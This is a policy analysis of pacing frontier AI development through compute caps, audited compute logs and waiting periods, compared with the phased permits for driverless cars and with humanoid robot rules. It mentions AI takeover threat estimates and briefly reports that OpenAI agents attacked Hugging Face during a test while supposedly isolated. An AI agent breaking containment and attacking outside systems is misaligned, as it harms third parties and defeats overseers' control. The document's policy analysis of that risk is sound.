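Checking a waiting period also requires knowing what the computers are doing, even though it seems easier because it only involves dates. A company could report that its new model was idle while running it on unmonitored machines. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that nearly every rule of this kind needs audited reports of computer use.

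Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job run on their chips, including the chip-hours, the model, the data used and the person who started it. Each company would classify its jobs as capabilities research or something else, and an auditor would check the records before the company published the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a developer under a 15% cap could be using 21%. The cap would still limit developers, but rivals would have reason to suspect each other.

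Classifying the jobs may be harder than counting them. Research on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful to its developer's researchers. A company under a cap would be tempted to label such work as safety research, and an auditor would often struggle to prove otherwise.

### Would China catch up?

A limit on American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. White reports that China has no plans to slow its own development, and that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organizations of "fearmongering". But the head of China's Ministry of State Security has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so Chinese leaders may have their own reasons to want some control over it.

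Those who favor pacing reply that Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that if US models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing as China, not a research lead of a few months. As AI gets better at doing work, extra computing becomes equivalent to extra researchers and workers.

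A rough calculation partly supports this. If China has 1 unit of computing and uses 64% of it for AI research, that is 0.64 units. The United States has 9 units, and under a 15% cap it would use 1.35, about twice as much. But several American companies share that computing. If five companies split it equally, each would use 0.27 units, less than half of what China could put into a single national project. Parrack considers both this possibility and the risk that export controls on chips fail.

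The American lead over China leaves less room for waiting periods than for caps on computing. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by six months to a year, and because many of them are Chinese, this is a rough guide to the size of the lead. A delay of two or three months would leave most of it intact, but a year's delay could erase it unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

### Who gains from a speed limit?

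Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *RTFB*, a reading of the California bills, that their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A start-up with $50 million would face no waiting period or cap under SB 27.

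Mowshowitz's reply works for small companies, but a challenger close to the leaders could still suffer. Once it spent $1 billion on frontier research, it would face the same percentage cap as a leader with ten times as many chips. It might also have few customers, so it couldn't earn much from the chips it had to take off research. A cap could therefore help the leaders stay in front, even while slowing them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting each company use a fixed amount of computing before the percentage applied.

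Companies might also earn more if a law made all of them slow down, as in the earlier two-company game. That would give them a selfish reason to support a common limit. The public gained in that game too, so the companies' self-interest doesn't show that the limit is bad, but it is a reason not to let them write the details.

People inside the companies also disagree about the details. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports SB 27, while a colleague known as Roon has mixed feelings and worries about caps based on a share of computing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke for the bill at its launch. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Adler said developers neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". A rule that slows all developers at once would address that fear.

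### What a delay costs

Slowing the loop would delay cures, cheaper energy and other benefits, if future models produce them. But waiting periods and compute caps don't restrict existing models. SB 27 would let customers use a new model immediately, and in Larsen and Dean's example the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers might get more capacity and lower prices at first, though they would wait longer for the next model.

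Suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and that a catastrophe would destroy them all. A four-month delay would lose a third of a year of benefits, or about 0.7% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would accept that trade, while someone who puts the whole risk below 0.7% would reject it. The calculation also doesn't account for how the loss is distributed, since a patient who dies during those four months gets nothing from the later years.

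A delay reduces the risk only if companies use the time for safety work. SB 27's minimum share of computing for safety and annawang's compulsory testing period are both meant to make them do so.

### Stopping altogether

Some critics think any such speed limit is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver must stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h.

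The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that another California bill, introduced with SB 27, would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has also called for a pause on advanced AI, presented a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, which does not necessarily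 mean they want a halt.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He sees SB 27 as a way to gain time for such a deal.

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht (2026) also opposes a pause in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, because a country that stopped might have to start again later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, since a government can adjust the speed as it learns more, but complains that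 nobody has agreed on what "pacing" means in practice.

The argument about China counts against any long American slowdown, not just a full stop, and that would include a waiting period if an agency kept extending it. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei believes, American companies could get some of that time from domestic limits and still be ahead. Lifland expects the research to take many years, which is longer than the American lead, so in his view the risk can't become very small without an agreement that includes China.

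## What has phased licensing of driverless vehicles shown?

No law yet makes an AI developer wait before using a new model, so the evidence on waiting periods and compute caps consists mostly of forecasts. Driverless vehicles provide evidence from actual regulation. California has required permits for testing them on public roads since 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when a company may remove the safety driver and when it may deploy its cars commercially. In 2026, regulators in both California and China stepped in after driverless cars failed in traffic. So far, regulators have been better at using permits to contain faults after they appear than to find them beforehand.

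### California's three steps

California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 that require a company to test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The state had previously kept heavy autonomous vehicles off its roads. The law firm Covington puts the total before deployment at 100,000 miles for a car and 1 million for a truck, including 200,000 in California. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission.

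The mileage rule delays a car company very little, because ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete a phase in 50 days.

The safety case should take more work. It must cover at least 14 areas, and California's DMV can bring in outside experts to help judge it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company describes the standards and methods it chose. The company must also explain how its evidence supports the case, but it doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which may be too extensive and technical. This keeps the review manageable but lets the company select what reviewers see first.

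Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define that phrase, so a company that knows exactly how many miles it must drive still can't know in advance how safe its cars must be.

A permit covers specific conditions, and a company needs a modified permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, such as to the level of automation or the days the cars operate. Covington warns that each modification requires more mileage and paperwork, so companies have to allow time for it.

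The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, even as a precaution. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking instead. The DMV had concluded that the old reports gave it little useful information about safety. The reports may also have discouraged caution, since a company could improve its figures by telling drivers to intervene less.

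The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without shutting down its service. In 2023, it suspended all the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, which General Motors stopped funding the next year. A regulator may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for one specific fault, so a narrower power can make action more likely.

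### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began selling freeway rides in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway service in four metropolitan areas. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software and returned to the freeways in late July.

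On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The public learned of the order on November 17.

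Waymo continued its service on city streets, providing more than half a million trips a week across all its markets. The company also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's DMV has no authority. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction therefore returned freeway driving to the first of California's three steps and left city driving at the third.

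The DMV acted within six days, before anyone was hurt, and stopped only the activity that had gone wrong. But it and Waymo had known about the fault for almost six months. Neither the DMV's earlier restrictions nor Waymo's fixes prevented the cars from entering another construction zone about three months after they returned to the freeways. Road crews set up closures in many ways, so software that handles the closures in its tests may still fail on others.

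To resume driving on California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they will meet. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV will decide whether the evidence is good enough and had given no timeline by November 18. Without an end date, Waymo can't wait for the restriction to expire, but it also can't plan its expansion. Outsiders don't know what evidence would be enough.

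Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the Route 101 entry caused no injuries or collisions. The restriction also lengthens trips that would have used a freeway, and some passengers may drive themselves instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, despite their trouble with construction zones, some of those passengers are now at greater risk.

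### China's freeze

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a fault in Baidu's cloud system and describes passengers stranded on main roads. One passenger said the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnected and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

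Baidu's service in Wuhan closed the next day. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told them to conduct safety reviews. The government also stopped issuing new permits across the industry. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites unnamed sources who said no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter another city. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

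The review ended in late June, and by July 24 some cities had begun issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits allowed Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen. Some accounts date the resumption to August, perhaps because passengers in three districts of Wuhan could call Baidu's cars again by August 3. In October, Xpeng received a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as the last major test before approval for commercial service.

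| | California's restriction | China's freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One company's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones | One company's cars stopped across a city |
| Companies affected | Waymo | All robotaxi companies |
| What stopped | Driverless trips and tests on freeways | New vehicles, tests and cities, plus Baidu's service in Wuhan |
| What continued | City service | Rivals' existing services |
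| Condition for resuming | Evidence that satisfies the DMV | A safety review of the whole industry |
| Length | No fixed end | About three months for permits, four for Baidu in Wuhan |

California's approach gives companies a better reason to be careful than China's does. While Waymo works on its software, its competitors can expand, so a careless company loses ground to careful ones. In China, Pony.ai and WeRide lost months of growth because of a failure at Baidu. For a company doubling its fleet every year, a three-month freeze would leave the fleet about 16% smaller than planned.

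However, Chinese officials may not have known at first whether other fleets had the same weakness. A temporary halt to expansion then makes sense, because a larger fleet would make a second failure worse. Officials could let each company resume expanding as soon as it showed that it didn't share the fault. Outsiders would have had trouble checking this, because neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by late July.

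Governments can also freeze approvals for reasons unrelated to safety. Chinese regulators did so for several months in late 2024 to calm public anger in Wuhan, where residents feared that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. Protecting jobs may be a legitimate reason to slow deployment, but a company can't end that kind of freeze by improving its vehicles.

### What a clean record can prove

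Mileage requirements look objective, but a small number of miles proves very little about rare accidents. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three explained earlier, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires

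3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet five times as safe would have only a 55% chance. If a death occurs, the company needs more miles, and extending the same calculation gives the following totals.

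| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in the same study, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show parity.

California's minimum of 50,000 miles is far below any of these figures. A company that drove that far without injuring anyone could say with 95% confidence only that its injury rate was less than about 80 times the human rate. The requirement can expose a system that fails constantly, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to assess rarer failures.

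The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the system stays the same, and neither assumption is quite true. Driving a test car 50,000 miles without a fault doesn't show what happens when the servers behind a thousand cars fail together, as they apparently did in Wuhan. Companies also update their software often, and a new version may behave differently from the one that drove most of the miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before deployment. They recommended developing other methods and adapting regulation as evidence came in.

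### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo now has much more evidence than test driving could have provided. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, a figure that covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter.

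Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to federal regulators by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It estimates the human rate from police reports and traffic data in the same areas, then adjusts for crashes that drivers never reported and for robotaxis spending more time on busy streets. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Waymo, used this approach in an earlier study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the estimated human rate.

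The human crash rate is the weakest part of the method, because nobody knows exactly how many crashes go unreported. But if Waymo had overestimated that rate by a third, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 76%. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high for there to be no reduction at all.

Waymo also compares its cars with all human drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher benchmark. The difference matters little when judging whether robotaxis make the streets safer, since they share those streets with everyone, but it matters to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

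Deaths are still too rare to support a strong conclusion. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths in 270 million miles, so Waymo could have none or several over that distance partly by luck. The count also depends on how involvement is defined. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

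An excellent average can also hide a dangerous activity. Suppose 95% of a company's miles are on city streets, where its cars cause 90% fewer injuries than people do, and 5% are on freeways, where they cause twice as many. If the human rate is the same on both, the company's overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195

of the human rate, a reduction of about 80%. So Waymo's record and the DMV's order are compatible. The record is a strong argument for letting the city service grow, but it reveals little about whether the cars are safe around people repairing a freeway at night. With so few entries into construction zones, the DMV would have had to wait for injuries before crash statistics showed a problem. It acted on near misses instead.

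### What waiting costs

To estimate the effect of delay, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compared allowing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives under nearly all of the hundreds of assumptions tested about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

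A simplified example shows where such a large number can come from. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. Driverless cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve by 8 percentage points each year until they are 90% safer, whether or not anyone uses them. After their release, they take over another 2% of all driving each year.

| Rule | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now, at 10% safer | 137,000 |
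| Wait ten years, until 90% safer | 40,000 |

Only about 26,000 of the 97,000 extra lives would be saved in the first ten years. The rest would be saved later, because a country that starts early has many more driverless cars on the road by the time they are very safe. If factories and customers were ready, so that a country that waited could catch up at once, waiting would lead to about 26,000 more deaths, which is still a lot but only about a quarter of the first estimate.

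The result also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they are released, which a regulator may not be able to verify. A mistake would do limited harm at first if the fleet was small. If the cars did 2% of the driving in the first year and were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause about 80 extra deaths. But those deaths could provoke a backlash, and one that kept the cars off the road for ten years would cancel most of the benefit of releasing them early. China's freeze lasted only a few months, but it followed an outage in which the reports mention no deaths.

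Kalra and Groves's argument supports early release in small numbers more clearly than it supports rapid growth. A company can learn from real traffic while expanding slowly, and expanding quickly into unfamiliar conditions risks an accident that delays the whole industry. But once a service has a safety record as good as Waymo's in cities, limiting its growth there probably leads to more deaths.

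### The federal limit on unusual vehicles

Under federal rules, carmakers instead certify that their own vehicles meet national safety standards, many of which assume that a person is driving. A company that wants to sell rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals generally needs an exemption, and a manufacturer can use one for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. This cap restricts companies such as Zoox, which designed its robotaxi without manual controls, but not Waymo's current cars, which have steering wheels.

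Zoox asked for an exemption in September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not decided by mid-2026, according to Covington's (2026) review of federal rules. To approve it, the agency generally must conclude that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards and that the exemption is in the public interest.

AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a draft bill from Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five years. A company could then add 450,000 such vehicles in five years, compared with 12,500 under the current cap. In 2017, the House passed a bill that would have raised the cap in yearly steps to 25,000, 50,000 and then 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. Gradual increases suit a new kind of vehicle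 better than one large jump, especially if regulators check the crash record before each increase.

The main federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving and let manufacturers remove manual controls. It would also override state laws on driverless vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could take away the power the DMV used against Waymo. Federal regulators can order recalls, but a recall in June didn't keep Waymo's cars out of construction zones in November.

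A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she predicted that the parties would eventually agree (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a consensus by June 17, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger transportation package. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

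Legislation on driverless trucks has made more progress. On May 22, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require makers of driverless trucks to show, through a safety case, that they are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. The full House had not passed it. The bill's standard would give companies a clearer target than California's "unreasonable risk".

Meanwhile, the 2,500-vehicle cap may become less important. NHTSA has proposed removing several requirements that make no sense in a vehicle without a driver, such as windshield wipers and foot-operated brakes. As the standards change, fewer vehicles will need exemptions, so fewer will fall under the cap. The cap was never designed to introduce driverless vehicles in stages. If lawmakers want to do that, they will need a fleet limit based on safety rather than on whether a vehicle lacks required equipment such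 as a steering wheel.

In June, NHTSA also abandoned a voluntary program for overseeing driverless vehicles. Companies' comments suggested that few would have joined, and safety advocates doubted that a voluntary program could do enough. The federal government's voluntary reviews of frontier AI models could run into the same problem.

### What carries over to software agents

The power to restrict one activity seems the easiest of California's tools to copy. After a series of errors, a regulator could bar a company's AI agents from making payments but let them keep answering emails. This works only for systems the company still controls, such as Waymo's fleet or an agent on the developer's own servers, not for models whose weights are public.

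Permit modifications would also suit agents, as long as they were required only for major changes and not for every software update. For example, a company might need approval before letting an agent spend more money or control industrial equipment.

AI agents have no good equivalent of the mile as a unit for comparing safety, because one task may be to summarize a page and the next to rewrite a hospital's database. Driving varies too, but regulators can compare crashes over millions of driverless miles with crashes over the same number of miles driven by people, using police reports for a rough count of the human crashes. Mistakes such as an accountant deleting the wrong record don't generate police reports, so regulators often lack a human error rate for comparison. For narrow jobs such as paying invoices, they could measure error rates by having auditors check a random sample of payments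 made by people and by agents.

AI agents would produce evidence faster than driverless cars. An agent service that handles a million tasks a day would reach 275 million tasks in about nine months. But a company can make a thousand more copies of an agent in minutes, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy, equip and park every car, which gives its regulator time to notice a problem. A regulator of agents would need to set a limit on growth in advance, and the limit should apply to the total number of agents running on the same model, because they share its flaws.

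Driverless cars also fail in public. People in Wuhan could see the stalled robotaxis, and a video of the Waymo on Interstate 280 spread widely before the DMV announced its order. An AI agent that copies confidential files may leave no sign that a bystander would notice. A permit system for agents would therefore depend much more on logs, outside inspectors and a duty to report near misses than one for cars does.

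California also requires a permit before a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, even with a safety driver. AI developers face no comparable requirement, although the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Lawmakers could require a permit to test agents with strong hacking abilities on the open internet and exempt tests in sealed environments, just as companies can test cars on a private track without a DMV permit. But a capable agent is much harder to contain than a car. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so inspectors would have to check the containment before a company could claim the exemption.

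## Who decides how fast humanoid robots enter homes and workplaces?

The makers and buyers of humanoid robots mostly decide how fast the robots spread, because humanoids face no equivalent of California's phased permits for driverless cars. A driverless car with a fault can usually pull over, but a humanoid that stops suddenly may fall on someone. Humanoids have spread slowly so far, mainly because few of them do enough useful work to justify their price.

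### Why an emergency stop isn't enough

Most industrial robots are arms on a fixed base. If a worker hits the emergency stop, the power goes off and brakes hold the arm still. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is drafting a safety standard for robots that balance themselves, warns that they "could become unstable in the absence of power". A safer kind of stop would keep the motors on until the robot had crouched or sat down. But crouching relies on the same sensors, motors and software that may have caused the emergency.

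A robot 1.7 meters tall can hit a person 1.5 meters away by toppling over, and a fall can do much more harm than a collision at walking speed. China's first national standards for humanoids recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily. If a 70-kilogram robot falls and its center of mass drops 0.8 meters, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly 60 times the robot's kinetic energy at that recommended speed.

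Energy when walking = ½ × 70 × 0.5² ≈ 9 joules

Energy when falling = 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

The fall releases about 60 times as much energy, though only part of it would reach a person underneath. A limit on walking speed does little to reduce this danger.

Humanoids also increasingly learn their movements from data, so engineers can't list everything such a robot might do. As with driverless cars, a software update can make its past safety record a less reliable guide. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. In a Chinese trial described in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a robot completed 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error. By the rule of three explained earlier, it could still average three errors per shift.

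Homes make safe deployment harder. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) relays a warning from Erikk Cass of iMerit about children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so he has an interest in making that claim, but his description of a family home is hard to dispute. Many homes also have stairs, and few have anyone trained to work near a heavy machine.

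### What fences and force limits can do

Factories traditionally keep robots behind fences, with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when someone enters. Some newer robot arms work beside people without a fence. They either slow down and stop as a person approaches, or limit their force and speed so that a bump is unlikely to cause serious injury.

A fence also protects people from a humanoid, since the robot can fall over inside it without hitting anyone. But the main reason to build a robot in human shape is to let it work where people already do, and a fence removes most of that advantage. In a narrow kitchen, a robot that stopped whenever someone came near would stand still for much of the day.

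A robot too weak to hurt anyone can't lift much, and the Chinese standards suggest that a humanoid should be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more. Even a gentle robot can drop such a load on a foot or spill boiling water on a child. A lighter robot would be less dangerous when it fell. At 30 kilograms, the robot in the example would release less than half as much energy, but it would also tip over more easily when carrying heavy loads.

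### Who can keep a humanoid off the market?

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a humanoid robot before it goes on sale. If a company learns that a household product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can then seek a recall. In workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can penalize employers who expose workers to recognized serious hazards. Both agencies mostly act after a danger becomes apparent. Injured people can also sue the maker under product liability law.

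The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, covers machines for homes as well as workplaces. Makers can still certify most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This seems to include a robot that keeps learning how to avoid people after it is sold. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot whose software stays fixed between updates. A maker could avoid the outside assessment by using conventional software for the safety functions and machine learning only for household tasks, which might also make the robot safer.

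Under the regulation, anyone who changes a machine after its sale in a way its maker didn't plan for must have its safety reassessed if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection. Software changes can count. But a maker that included future updates in its original assessment may not need a new one, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how broadly assessors let companies describe those updates.

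Engineers often use technical standards to show that a machine complies with such laws. Existing standards leave gaps for humanoids, as the British standards body BSI explained when ISO was considering a new standard for balancing robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the main standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around.

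| Standard | What it covers | Status | Main gap for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Safety of industrial robots | Published in 2025 | Consumer products, places open to the public, and the risks of mobility |
| ISO 13482 | Safety of service robots, including household ones | First published in 2014 | Factories and warehouses |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes, and robots that an operator steers entirely |
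| International standard for legged service robots | How well they walk, climb stairs and cross obstacles | Published by September 2026 | Measures performance, not safety |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Perception, planning, movement, handling and simulated tests | In force from April 1, 2027 | Mostly measure performance |

凤凰网 reported the publication of the legged-robot standard on September 1 and called it the first international standard of its kind. Buyers can use it to compare how two robots handle the same slope, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still fall dangerously when it fails.

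DIN, the German standards body, says a European version of the draft safety standard is also planned. It is unlikely to be ready when the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January, so companies will have to justify more of their safety choices case by case. American companies can use an existing national standard for industrial mobile robots. ANSI, the American standards body, says a 2026 part of that standard sets out the duties of businesses that use the robots.

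*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with much less on cybersecurity and standards. Physical safety and cybersecurity overlap in a humanoid, because someone who hacks a home robot gains control of its cameras and arms.

### China's two roles

China is writing more rules for humanoids than anyone else while pushing companies to deploy them. In August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The plan's subjects include capability grades, safety rules, ethical requirements and a unique identifier for every robot, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Two months earlier, the same ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies had launched an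 initiative to put humanoids into regular use. It aims for "deployment capacity at the 10,000-unit scale" by the end of 2026, though that many robots may not actually be deployed by then.

The deployment target is therefore due three months before the first six national standards take effect, and more than a year before most of the planned 100. This order is partly sensible, since engineers need experience from real factories to write useful tests, and common connectors and software interfaces would make parts cheaper. E Lei, who works on standards at a Beijing humanoid center that led the drafting of the movement rules, told Beijing Daily that the figures are only minimums.

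The standards set minimum success rates that are low for home use, at 90% when a robot picks up rigid objects with one arm and 85% for fragile or easily deformed ones. A robot that just met the 85% minimum would fail about six times while unloading 40 glasses. Some of those failures would only mean trying again, but others would break a glass.

E's center also develops its own humanoids. One of them, Tiangong Ultra, won a 100-meter race in 8.64 seconds, an average speed 23 times the recommended limit near people. Keeping to the limit will often depend on the robot's software, because the hardware can go far faster. Developers can offer useful expertise on the standards, but they also benefit from standards their own products already meet. The ministry has a similar conflict, because it may hesitate to enforce a rule that would make it miss its deployment target. In the 1970s, the United States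 split up its Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### San Mateo County's permits

The first American permit system for humanoid robots may come from a county government. On August 11, 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, unanimously adopted a resolution on commercial humanoids. They only told county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, so no business needed a permit as a result of the vote. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) nonetheless described permits and an emergency kill switch as new requirements.

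The draft returned to the supervisors a month later, and on September 15 they voted 4–0 to advance it. Final adoption was still pending on September 18, and the ordinance would take effect 30 days after adoption. It would apply only in the county's unincorporated areas, as The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) notes, so a warehouse inside one of the county's cities wouldn't need a permit.

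A business would need one for a partly autonomous robot that has a lithium-ion battery and cameras or sensors and operates where workers or the public can go. It would have to disclose safety information and assess the economic effects. For each worker the robot replaced, the business could offer another job with at least equal pay, give 60 days' notice and severance, or pay into a retraining fund, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026).

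The ordinance would slow deployment mainly by making it more expensive. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote it, told KQED that he didn't intend to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it. He wants data on where the robots are and money to fight battery fires. Market researchers disagree widely about how many humanoids do real work, so even a small county's records would be useful. Those records wouldn't reveal much about private homes, however, because the ordinance applies to businesses and not to families that buy their own robots.

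### A safety plan and a funding round

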